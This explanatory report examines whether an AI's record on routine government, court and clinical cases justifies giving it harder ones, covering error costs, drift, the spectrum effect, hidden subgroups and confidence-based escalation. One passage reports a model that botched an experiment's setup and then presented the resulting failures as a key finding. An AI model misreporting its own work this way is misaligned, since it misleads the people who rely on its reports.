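# Deciding when an AI proven on routine cases is ready for harder ones

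## What does it mean to move an AI from routine cases to harder ones?

Courts, benefits agencies, tax offices, immigration departments and clinics decide enormous numbers of individual cases, and many now leave part of that work to AI. Usually an institution starts the system on its most repetitive cases, watches how it does, and then lets it do more. Utah began with prescription refills before it turned to first prescriptions, and the American Arbitration Association started its AI arbitrator on construction disputes that the parties argue on paper alone. "AI" here includes programs that apply hand-written rules, some of them decades old, as well as statistical models and the language models behind today's chatbots.

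A case category is a group of cases that an institution handles under one label, such as refill requests or visitor visas. A routine case is a common type of case that staff expect to follow a standard path. Expansion means any increase in what the AI is allowed to do. The institution has to work out what it can infer about the next cases from a good record on the first ones.

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has expanded its use of automated tools in stages. In 2018 it began using a system to sort visitor visa applications from China and India and, in simple cases, to approve the applicant's eligibility, which is one part of the application. In January 2022 it added a model for all other countries, and in October 2022 one for visitors already in Canada. By May 2024 its tools covered all spousal and partner applications, according to IRCC's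 *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister. None of these tools can refuse an applicant or recommend a refusal.

### Why institutions start with repetitive work

Volume is the plainest reason to use AI. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) picked visa applications from China and India because there were so many of them. Its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that eligibility assessments on routine files became 87% faster, though that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Backlogs add urgency. Roy's *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bagchi, a justice of India's Supreme Court, proposed round-the-clock AI courts for divorces by mutual consent, citing more than 50 million pending cases. In the United States, Ho, Martin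 and colleagues describe understaffed state agencies trying AI on benefits claims. One agency claimed that its system had cleared a massive backlog in a month.

Repetitive cases also tend to arrive on standard forms. When a debt collector sues and the debtor never answers, the court mostly has to check the collector's papers against a fixed list of legal requirements. Stanford researchers worked with judges and research attorneys in Los Angeles to build a tool for this. The Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* reports that in a controlled study, reviewers who used the tool were roughly 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who didn't.

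A department with years of past decisions can also train a system on them and use them to check its answers. IRCC does the first. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can scan a large number of old applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls the kind of work that suits this approach Type 1 administrative action, meaning the high-volume application of criteria to facts with relatively little discretion. It argues that if agencies ran such decisions through one or a few systems, they could evaluate and correct them more rigorously than they can when people make them.

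Automation can also influence which cases are routine. In *Technological Due Process*, an early study of automated government, law professor Danielle Citron warned that agencies may come to favor policies made of simple questions because those are easier to turn into code, even where there are strong reasons for a more nuanced policy. If she is right, some cases are routine only because somebody simplified the rule to make it easier to automate.

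### Frequency, difficulty and stakes

The word "routine" conflates how often a type of case occurs, how likely the AI is to get it wrong, and how serious a mistake would be. The word is convenient because common cases are often also easy and low-stakes, but they aren't always.

Suppose a decorator bills a customer $600 for painting a room. The customer thinks the job was poor and sends a $400 check with "full and final settlement" written on the back. The decorator deposits the check and sues for the other $200. The court sees thousands of unpaid bills a year, and $200 is a small sum, but this case is harder because the court must decide whether depositing the check ended the debt. In common-law countries, the answer can depend on whether the two sides honestly disputed the price beforehand, and on what the decorator said and did on receiving the money. Lawyers have argued about such checks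 for more than a century. A system that had correctly decided 5,000 unpaid bills by subtracting payments from invoices would do the same here and award $200, which would be correct only by luck.

The opposite combination, an easy decision that does great harm when it is wrong, occurs in real benefits systems. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated, rule-based system that enforces the conditions on unemployment payments. Under the framework, a third penalty meant cancellation of the payment. Until 2022, officials had no legal discretion over the penalty once they had found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse, so the final step was simple to program. The person affected lost a payment that was already below the poverty line, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) warns that the effect of such a loss can be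 catastrophic.

A little arithmetic helps to keep the properties apart. For any one type of case, the expected yearly cost of errors is

n × p × c,

where n is the number of cases, p the chance that the system gets one wrong, and c the average cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a system decides 10,000 parking disputes a year, errs on 2% of them, and each error costs somebody $50. That comes to $10,000. Suppose it also decides 200 housing disputes, errs on 10%, and each error costs $20,000. That comes to $400,000. The system's overall accuracy is 97.8%, yet the housing disputes, about 2% of the cases, produce nearly 98% of the loss.

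Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same kind of multiplication to score AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. They multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

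IRCC considers a visitor application routine if an officer would very likely approve it. This is a prediction about the outcome, and it does not exactly match any of the three properties. The department limits the stakes separately, by never letting the tool refuse an application. Officers read the files that the tool does not mark as routine, and they approve most of those too.

### The four directions of expansion

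An institution can widen an AI's remit in four ways:

- New categories: a visa tool for applicants from China and India starts to handle applicants from everywhere else.
- Higher stakes: a system that decided unpaid bills of up to $500 now decides unpaid bills of up to $20,000.
- Less review: a clerk who used to check every decision before it went out now checks one in fifty.
- More authority: a tool that approved eligibility and left the rest to an officer starts to issue the visa itself.

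Real expansions often combine these directions. Canada's step from visitor visas to spousal applications opened a new category and raised the stakes, since the decisions now affected whether a couple could settle in the country together. The tool's authority did not change. Justice Bagchi's proposal would extend AI to more categories of case but give it less authority in some of them. AI would decide consensual divorces, but in bounced-check, land acquisition and debt recovery cases it would only predict a verdict, which the judge would receive before the lawyers began to argue.

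Reducing human review lets more errors reach people, but the change is easy to overlook because the cases, the software and the measured accuracy stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person approves each output, but unacceptable if it runs on its own.

Systems differ in how much they leave to a person. Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a human decision-maker. IRCC's visitor tool escalates the eligibility question in any case that it does not class as routine. Even on routine files, an officer runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. End-to-end automation means that no human takes part in the case. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two rule-based systems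 that can approve some applications this way, one for electronic travel authorizations and one for emergency travel from Ukraine. Escalation is more cautious, but it protects people only if the system can identify which cases to pass on. A system might not have passed on the decorator's $200 claim, which would probably have looked like any other unpaid bill.

A gate is the evidence and the decision that an institution requires before an expansion takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a closed pilot to real use, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. They also want the requirements to rise with the agent's autonomy. Canada uses a different gate, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates how much a system could affect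 people and sets safeguards to match. The emergency travel system for Ukrainians went through this assessment, but the electronic travel authorization system did not because IRCC developed it before the requirement existed.

### Three kinds of system, and how each fails

A rule-based system follows if-then instructions that people wrote. Its appeal is that it treats every case the same way, but this consistency also causes its typical failure, which is to repeat the same error whenever a faulty rule applies. Citron found that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, without meaning to make policy, and the altered rules then apply to everyone.

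A rule can also become wrong without any change to the code. In April 2022 Australia's parliament amended the law on cancelling unemployment payments. Officials had been required to impose a penalty, but now they had discretion and had to consider the person's circumstances first. The cases looked the same as before, and nobody updated the computer system. It cancelled payments automatically for 964 people before this was paused in July 2024, and the quality checks at both responsible agencies missed the error. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a neighboring provision after the pause. In principle, an agency that finds such a rule can trace everyone affected if the system records how it reached each decision. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not keep these records.

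A trained classifier learns from past cases which features went with which outcome, rather than following hand-written rules, and gives each new case a label or a score. What it has learned holds for the proportions of different kinds of case in its training data and for the way that data reached it. When either changes, its accuracy drifts. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, detected significant data shifts from changes in patient demographics, hospital type, admission route and laboratory tests.

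Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical prediction models for 18 to 24 months after deployment in one large healthcare organization. All four got worse, although nobody changed them. One model estimated the risk of sepsis. Before deployment, it had an 80% chance of ranking a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who did not. From the sixth month on, that chance was 75%. Its risk estimates worsened more than its ranking did. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme, fell from 0.99 to 0.69.

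Changes in the patient population explained little of the decline. Missing inputs and late-arriving data tracked it much more closely, though evidence from four models in one organization can only show an association. A classifier's performance can evidently decline even when it isn't given new kinds of cases. Adding a new category is likely to worsen performance more, because new cases often come with new forms, new offices and different record-keeping habits.

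Many systems combine machine learning with fixed rules. Some of IRCC's tools, for example, use machine learning to find patterns in old files, and the department then turns those patterns into if-then rules that people can read and review. Such a tool can still go out of date, as a classifier can, and it can repeat the same mistake every time a faulty rule applies.

A language model is harder to predict because it can treat cases differently when they look alike to a reader, and can treat cases the same when they need different treatment. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested the second problem on unemployment claims in *Learning When Not to Decide*. With help from Colorado's labor department, they wrote 250 questions about the state's rules. In 56% of the questions, they left out between one and four legally required facts, so the right answer was to make no decision yet. In one example,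 a worker loses a job for using a controlled substance at work, and the law sets five requirements. The models decided correctly when the file contained all five facts, but standard models still made a decision when one was removed.

Four AI products from late 2025, given the relevant law and official guidance, got 84% to 90% of complete cases right but averaged 15% on incomplete ones. They tended to do worse the closer an incomplete case was to being complete. When a single fact was missing, two of the four recognized the gap only 7% of the time. An office whose routine claims always arrived complete would have seen only the 84% to 90% accuracy. Afane and colleagues note that old rule-based expert systems handled missing information better, because a decision tree stopped when it lacked a fact it needed.

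*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) shows the first problem, different answers to the same case. The researchers took 500 questions from American court decisions in which the judges had disagreed, and asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with settings that should remove randomness. Across the repeats, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models are old now, and the questions were chosen to be hard.

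Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general office tasks, running each task five times. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two agents with 50% accuracy can therefore score 1 and 0. If an agent solves the same half of the tasks every time, an institution could give it that half, but if it solves every task only half the time, no group of tasks is safe to give it. Consistency was low across the 15 models, and many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

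Telling a language model to be more careful helps it recognize incomplete cases but makes it less accurate on complete ones. When Afane and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to withhold a decision if facts were missing, it recognized 90% of the incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. A staged method, in which the model listed the legal requirements, checked each against the file and then reviewed its own check, did better overall, with 89% on both kinds of case. The gaps in that test were clear because they were made by deleting a fact. Real files have vaguer gaps, such as conflicting accounts from an employer and a worker, and the staged method has not yet been tested on a set of those.

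## Does success on routine cases predict success on harder ones?

A good record on routine cases is useful evidence about slightly harder cases that need the same kind of work. The evidence gets weaker as the new cases get harder, and it may be worth nothing if they require a skill that the routine cases never tested.

Video games allow a clean comparison of easy and hard cases, because the rules and the screen stay the same while the difficulty rises. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The first result alone would have given little reason to expect the second. At the hardest setting, one other model won 20% of its games and the rest won almost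 none, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

### The spectrum effect

Medicine has a similar problem called the spectrum effect, in which a test's measured accuracy changes with the range of patients in the study. Suppose a blood test catches 95% of advanced tumors but only 50% of early ones. Researchers who try it on hospital patients with advanced cancer will report that it catches 95% of cancers. If a clinic then offers the same test to people without symptoms, and four in five cancers in that group are early, it will catch only 59% of them (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50).

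A trial on routine cases resembles the hospital study. If a benefits agency tests its system only on people who clearly do or don't qualify, the system can score very well without ever deciding a borderline claim.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps to show how much a high score leaves open. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as

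1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the person or system taking the test and β is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Now take two systems, one that gets 98% of routine cases right and one that gets 99.5%. An institution would need a lot of cases to tell them apart. On cases four units harder, the formula predicts that the first system will get 47% right and the second 78%.

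The formula assumes that a single scale of difficulty fits every case and every system. Real cases don't fit one scale so neatly, and the findings of the studies below differ on how far ability on routine cases carries over to harder ones.

### Training on easy examples

When a model trained only on easy examples also improves on hard ones, machine learning researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this often happens. In their experiments, training on easy examples gave models 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones.

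Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of hard questions correctly before training and 60% after training on hard examples. If training on easy examples instead brings it to 56%, it gets 80% of the improvement that hard examples would give. This is useful to developers because hard examples are often expensive to collect and contain more labeling errors. It is less reassuring to a court or an agency, since the model still gets 44% of the hard questions wrong. Hase and colleagues also warn that the benefit may shrink when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones, and that the models may have memorized some of the hard answers beforehand.

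A later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), found more limited transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues used the Rasch model to rank the questions in six well-known test sets by difficulty, based on answers from more than 4,000 language models to each set. They split each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on the groups closest in difficulty to the training group. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training.

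The studies' results may differ partly because one divided the questions more finely by difficulty. Earlier work often compared one easy group with one hard group, which can hide a gradual decline. Both studies also measure what a model learns from easy examples, whereas an institution usually has a finished model and wants to know what the model's record predicts. Still, if ability declines as the gap in difficulty grows, even when researchers train the model to handle harder questions, an institution should be wary of assuming that success on routine cases will extend to harder ones without such training.

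The form of the material matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simpler versions of a task and tested them on more complex ones. Nearly every training method helped, but transfer was harder when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. In a benefits office, an AI proven on routine applications may therefore handle a longer one on the usual form more easily than a simple one in a handwritten letter.

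### Difficulty for people and for models

An institution that expands an AI's use step by step needs to know which cases are harder, and it normally asks its staff. But the cases they rank as harder may not be harder for the AI. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty scores with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated moderately with the model-based scores in one set of math problems (0.49) and practically not at all in another (−0.08).

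Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported somewhat different results in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Questions that people considered easy did tend to be easier for models. But even among the easy questions, there was no level of difficulty at which the larger and more heavily trained models made no mistakes or human supervisors could catch the ones they made. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do.

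The two findings can both hold, because human judgment of difficulty may be useful on average and still be a poor guide to individual cases. The individual cases matter most to an institution that relies on a "safe" category to cut back human review, because nobody will be checking the cases in that category.

The models in the *Nature* paper are old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures from models released shortly afterwards, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common the failures were.

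Models from 2026 still sometimes combine advanced work with elementary mistakes. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This is again a single example, but it suggests that a reviewer who checks only the difficult parts of a model's work could miss a serious error in the setup.

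Some observers describe current models as "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His description is an impression from use, not a measurement.

### Predicting success from what a case demands

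If neither average accuracy nor human intuition is enough, an alternative is to describe what each case requires and compare that with what the system can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental skills, such as logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete.
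2. A language model, GPT-4o, graded 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. On a sample, its grades agreed closely with those of five people.
3. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. For each model and each scale, they estimated the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, and called this its ability.
4. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor. It takes the 18 grades of a new question, plus a number for how hard it is to guess the answer, and estimates the model's chance of getting the question right.

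The third step deals with the spectrum effect. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of one group of natural science questions correctly. Adding copies of the group's hardest questions would have pushed the score below 40% but left the model's estimated ability at 4.3. A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time on tasks at that level, so an institution would want to give it tasks well below that level.

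A court might use the scales to compare the decorator's $200 claim with an ordinary unpaid bill. Both would get a low grade for arithmetic, but the decorator's claim would get a much higher grade for legal knowledge. The court could then see that the 5,000 correct decisions had never tested the system's legal knowledge at that level.

The researchers tested the predictor by measuring how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 50%, as would using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question. The predictor scored 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on tasks the researchers had left out of its training, and 75% when they left out whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. With the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, its score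 dropped by 5 to 11 points in the last test.

The method carries over to new material better than an average does, but it ranks about one pair in four wrongly on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think much of the loss of accuracy comes from gaps in their data, which did not cover every combination of demands. An institution with only routine cases would have larger gaps. If none of its past cases needed much legal knowledge, no statistical method could learn from them how the system handles cases that do. The test also used written questions with known answers, and the most advanced model in it was OpenAI's o1, which is now old.

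Staff may overlook length as a source of difficulty. A long case gives a system more chances to go wrong, even if every step is simple. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 10-step case without error about 90% of the time, but a 50-step case only about 60% of the time.

### From test scores to real work

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch can combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This suggests that a system that is good at one kind of case is more likely than a weak system to be good at the next. But the correlation is imperfect. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored above Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index and below it on software. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that knowledge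 depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved their logic more. A small reasoning model might therefore apply a rule well when the file contains it but do badly when it has to know the rule already.

Epoch also tested how benchmark scores relate to its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt per task, without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points, graded by the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Hong and colleagues still consider 65% a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work. They add that the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled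 to turn them into usable experiments.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the benchmark index. The October round had few tasks and one attempt at each, so if the November round was similar, luck could explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that it is risky to choose a system for one office's cases by its general score.

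One case from the October round closely resembles the decision courts and agencies face. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when Epoch asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, the result was cluttered and hard to read. Both tasks produce a chart, but the second also requires judging what to leave out.

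How well a record predicts success on harder cases also depends on the standard used to judge the work. A Fortune article (2026) on research from MIT reports that AI models in late 2025 did minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks. When the researchers required superior work, the chance of success never rose above 50%. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. An agency that accepts rough summaries in routine cases may need precise ones in contested cases, and its record on routine cases won't show whether the system can write them.

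Results like these go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter. The next model may be able to handle a category of cases that today's model can't. But an institution that switches models loses some of its evidence, because its track record is for the old model.

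### When transfer is a fair bet

Success is most likely to carry over when the new cases need the same skill, arrive in the same form and can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a court raises the limit on the unpaid bills its system can decide from $500 to $5,000. The system still subtracts payments from invoices, the invoices still come on the same form, and the usual mistake is still a wrong sum. Each mistake will cost more, which is a reason for more checking. But the court has no particular reason to expect more mistakes unless people dispute larger bills more often, which it can check in its own files.

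A system's track record covers only the kinds of error it could have made. The Canadian visitor visa tool cannot refuse anyone, so its record can show how often it approves people whom an officer would have turned down, but not how often it would wrongly refuse people. That record would not justify letting the tool refuse people, even if the applicants and the forms stayed the same.

The size of the step also matters. Slay the Spire requires similar skills, shows the same screen and punishes the same mistakes at every difficulty, yet the best models went from winning almost every game to losing most of them as the difficulty rose. A move to slightly harder cases is more likely to succeed, but staff may misjudge which cases are only slightly harder, so the institution has to measure the system's performance on them.

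Success on routine cases probably won't carry over to a case that needs a different skill, even if the case has the same label. The decorator's claim is an example, since a perfect record in subtraction doesn't show how often the system would misapply the law on settling debts.

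## How do hard cases hide inside an easy category?

Suppose a benefits agency's system decides 10,000 claims with the same label. Most are ordinary, but 500 are unusual in some way, perhaps because the claimant has two part-time jobs in different states.

| | Claims | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 0.4% | 38 |
| Unusual | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.4% | 138 |

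Unusual claims make up one case in twenty but account for 100 of the 138 errors. The agency sees only the bottom row, where 98.6% accuracy can look like a good reason to expand. If 40% of the claims in the next category are unusual, the error rate will rise to 8.2% (0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 20%). Staff may suspect that an update broke the system, when only the case mix (the proportions of different kinds of case) has changed.

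A spot check probably won't alert the agency. In a random sample of 100 decisions, a reviewer can expect about five unusual claims, one of them decided wrongly, and one error in 100 looks like bad luck. The unusual claims are a subgroup, a set of cases within one category that share a feature affecting how often the system errs. The agency can't see the problem until someone counts those claims separately.

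### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Medical AI researchers call this problem hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured it in several collections of X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Their most striking example is collapsed lungs, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A patient with a drain is usually out of danger, but an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

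The team ran an existing classifier on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, so the team could score the two groups separately.

The classifier scored 87% overall at ranking X-rays with a collapsed lung above X-rays without one. It scored 94% for collapsed lungs with a drain and 77% for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease.

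A subgroup can also be hard because it is rare or subtle. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture classifier with an almost perfect overall score. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. However, the test included 38 subtle fractures, so the gap amounts to about three patients.

Developers can close a gap like the one for drains once they know about it. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a chest X-ray system with much broader training. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, they report a score of 98.1% for simple collapsed lungs and good results in several clinically important subgroups. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out all images with drains and still reported a score above 94%.

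But new gaps can appear when researchers look at finer groups. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a commercial system could tell if tubes and lines were in the right place. Several of the researchers worked for the system's maker. The system did well on most types of tube but worse on thin lines that enter through the arm. It also rated ten badly placed breathing tubes satisfactory, and all ten patients had a second device, such as a feeding tube. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the test set had too few of the rarer devices for the researchers to look further.

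### Where hidden subgroups come from

Institutions usually design their labels for administration, and cases with the same label can need very different decisions. "Collapsed lung" covers both treated and untreated patients, "unpaid bill" covers the decorator's $200 claim, and "refill" covers some risky drugs on Utah's list. The labels work well for sending files to the right desk, which may be all anyone wanted from them before machines began making the decisions.

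The fact that makes a case unusual often isn't in the file. Australia's income averaging, for example, spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over the year, which worked for people with steady jobs but failed for people with irregular ones.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had a similar problem with Child Benefit, which it calls a "fairly simple" benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC looked for parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming. The government compared benefit records with airline passenger data and listed claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The list came from a simple data match, and HMRC staff, not software, decided whether to suspend or end a payment.

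In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC found 54% of the people it investigated ineligible. For the wider 2025 rollout, it had to use temporary staff who weren't trained to check payroll records, so it moved that step to the end of the process. It then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, of whom only 38% turned out to be ineligible.

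Some of the others had canceled a trip at the last minute, but the flight data recorded intended journeys as well as real ones. Some had flown out and come back by ferry or train. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown abroad and returned through the Republic of Ireland, over a land border the data didn't cover. In the data, all of them looked like people who had left for good.

The pilot tested the data match together with the payroll check, so it couldn't show how well the match would work alone. The change in the check probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 54% to 38%. The rollout also searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC later made it easier to pass by letting people confirm their eligibility by phone.

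Common facts can also combine to form rare subgroups. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a claimant can combine in more than a million ways, so even a large agency will never have seen most of these combinations. A system may have handled thousands of claimants who are self-employed, thousands who share custody of a child and thousands who moved last year, but only two or three who fit all three descriptions.

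Finally, an error can stay hidden because the person it harmed says nothing. HMRC ended payments to claimants who didn't answer its letter, so an eligible parent who never opened it would probably have been counted as a correct finding. HMRC noted that complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise during the rollout, but the rollout affected only about one in 290 of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit, so even a serious problem might not have shown up in the total. HMRC noticed the problem because phone calls from the people under investigation rose sharply.

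### Why escalating uncertain cases isn't enough

One remedy is selective classification, in which the system decides only the cases where its confidence score is high enough. The score is usually the probability the system assigns to its answer. If it is below a threshold, the system abstains, and a person can decide the case instead.

For a threshold t, the accuracy on the cases the system still decides is

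C(t) / (C(t) + W(t)),

where C(t) is the share of all cases that it gets right with a confidence of at least t, and W(t) is the share that it gets wrong with a confidence of at least t. A higher threshold reduces both. Accuracy improves only if the wrong answers drop out at a faster rate than the right ones, and they won't if the system is confident when it is wrong.

Suppose the benefits agency escalates the 500 claims with the lowest confidence. Of these, 400 are ordinary, including 30 of the 38 ordinary claims the system gets wrong, and 100 are unusual, including 20 of the 100 unusual claims it gets wrong. The system's accuracy on the 9,500 claims it still decides is 99.1%, up from 98.6%. The gap between the two groups has widened, because the error rate on ordinary claims has fallen from 0.4% to less than 0.1%, while the system still gets 80 of the remaining 400 unusual claims wrong,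 the same 20% as before.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found gaps like this in practice. They trained models on five collections of photos, texts and X-rays, then gradually raised the confidence the models needed to answer. Average accuracy rose in all five. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the group with the lowest accuracy improved from 65% to 75% when the models answered only half of the questions, while the next-lowest group improved from 77% to 95%. In three other collections, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In the celebrity photos, that group's accuracy fell steadily because the models were more likely to be wrong about it when they were more confident.

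Jones and colleagues also proved a result that partly explains this. When a group's confidence scores follow a common kind of symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy on the group if the system is right about it more than half the time, and reduces accuracy if the system is right less than half the time. Lopsided distributions can behave differently. In two of the collections, the models were right about the worst group more than half the time, but their accuracy on it still rose at first and then fell as the threshold increased.

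The researchers chose collections in which models were known to rely on shortcuts, such as judging a bird by the background of the photo, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Other results are more encouraging. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), a standard model that abstained on 30% of online comments cut its error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. Abstaining nearly closed the gaps for comments that mentioned Muslims, women or men, but not for those that mentioned white people. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender. They abstained more often for older students, probably because those students' math questions were harder.

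Language models have the same weakness, and in them it seems to be worst on hard questions. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models the same exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. Given one right and one wrong answer in English, a model was more confident in the right one 82% of the time. In the African languages this fell to 60% (guessing would give 50%). If the models had to keep to their English error rate, they could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Rescaling the confidence scores doesn't help, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order.

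When Grimbly compared the African-language results with only the hardest English questions, the gap nearly vanished, because confidence was also a poor guide on those questions. Language may still matter, since most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English. The models were also much smaller than today's best, whose confidence scores may be more reliable. But the scores worked worst on hard cases, which are the cases an agency relies on them to pick out.

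Some remedies require the agency to know the subgroups already. Jones and colleagues got much more even results by training models to do well on the worst group, which meant labeling the groups in the training data. An agency can also set a separate error limit for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this, and warns that groups with high error rates will then get fewer automatic decisions. In a benefits office, people in those groups would wait longer for an answer.

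Escalation can affect the human reviewers too. According to *Too Much of the Same* (2026), current methods send people a disproportionate number of cases from the less common class, so reviewers no longer see the normal mix. Psychologists have found that people miss a kind of target more often when they rarely see it. A reviewer who sees almost only claims that should be rejected may therefore overlook the few that deserve approval.

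### How to find the subgroups

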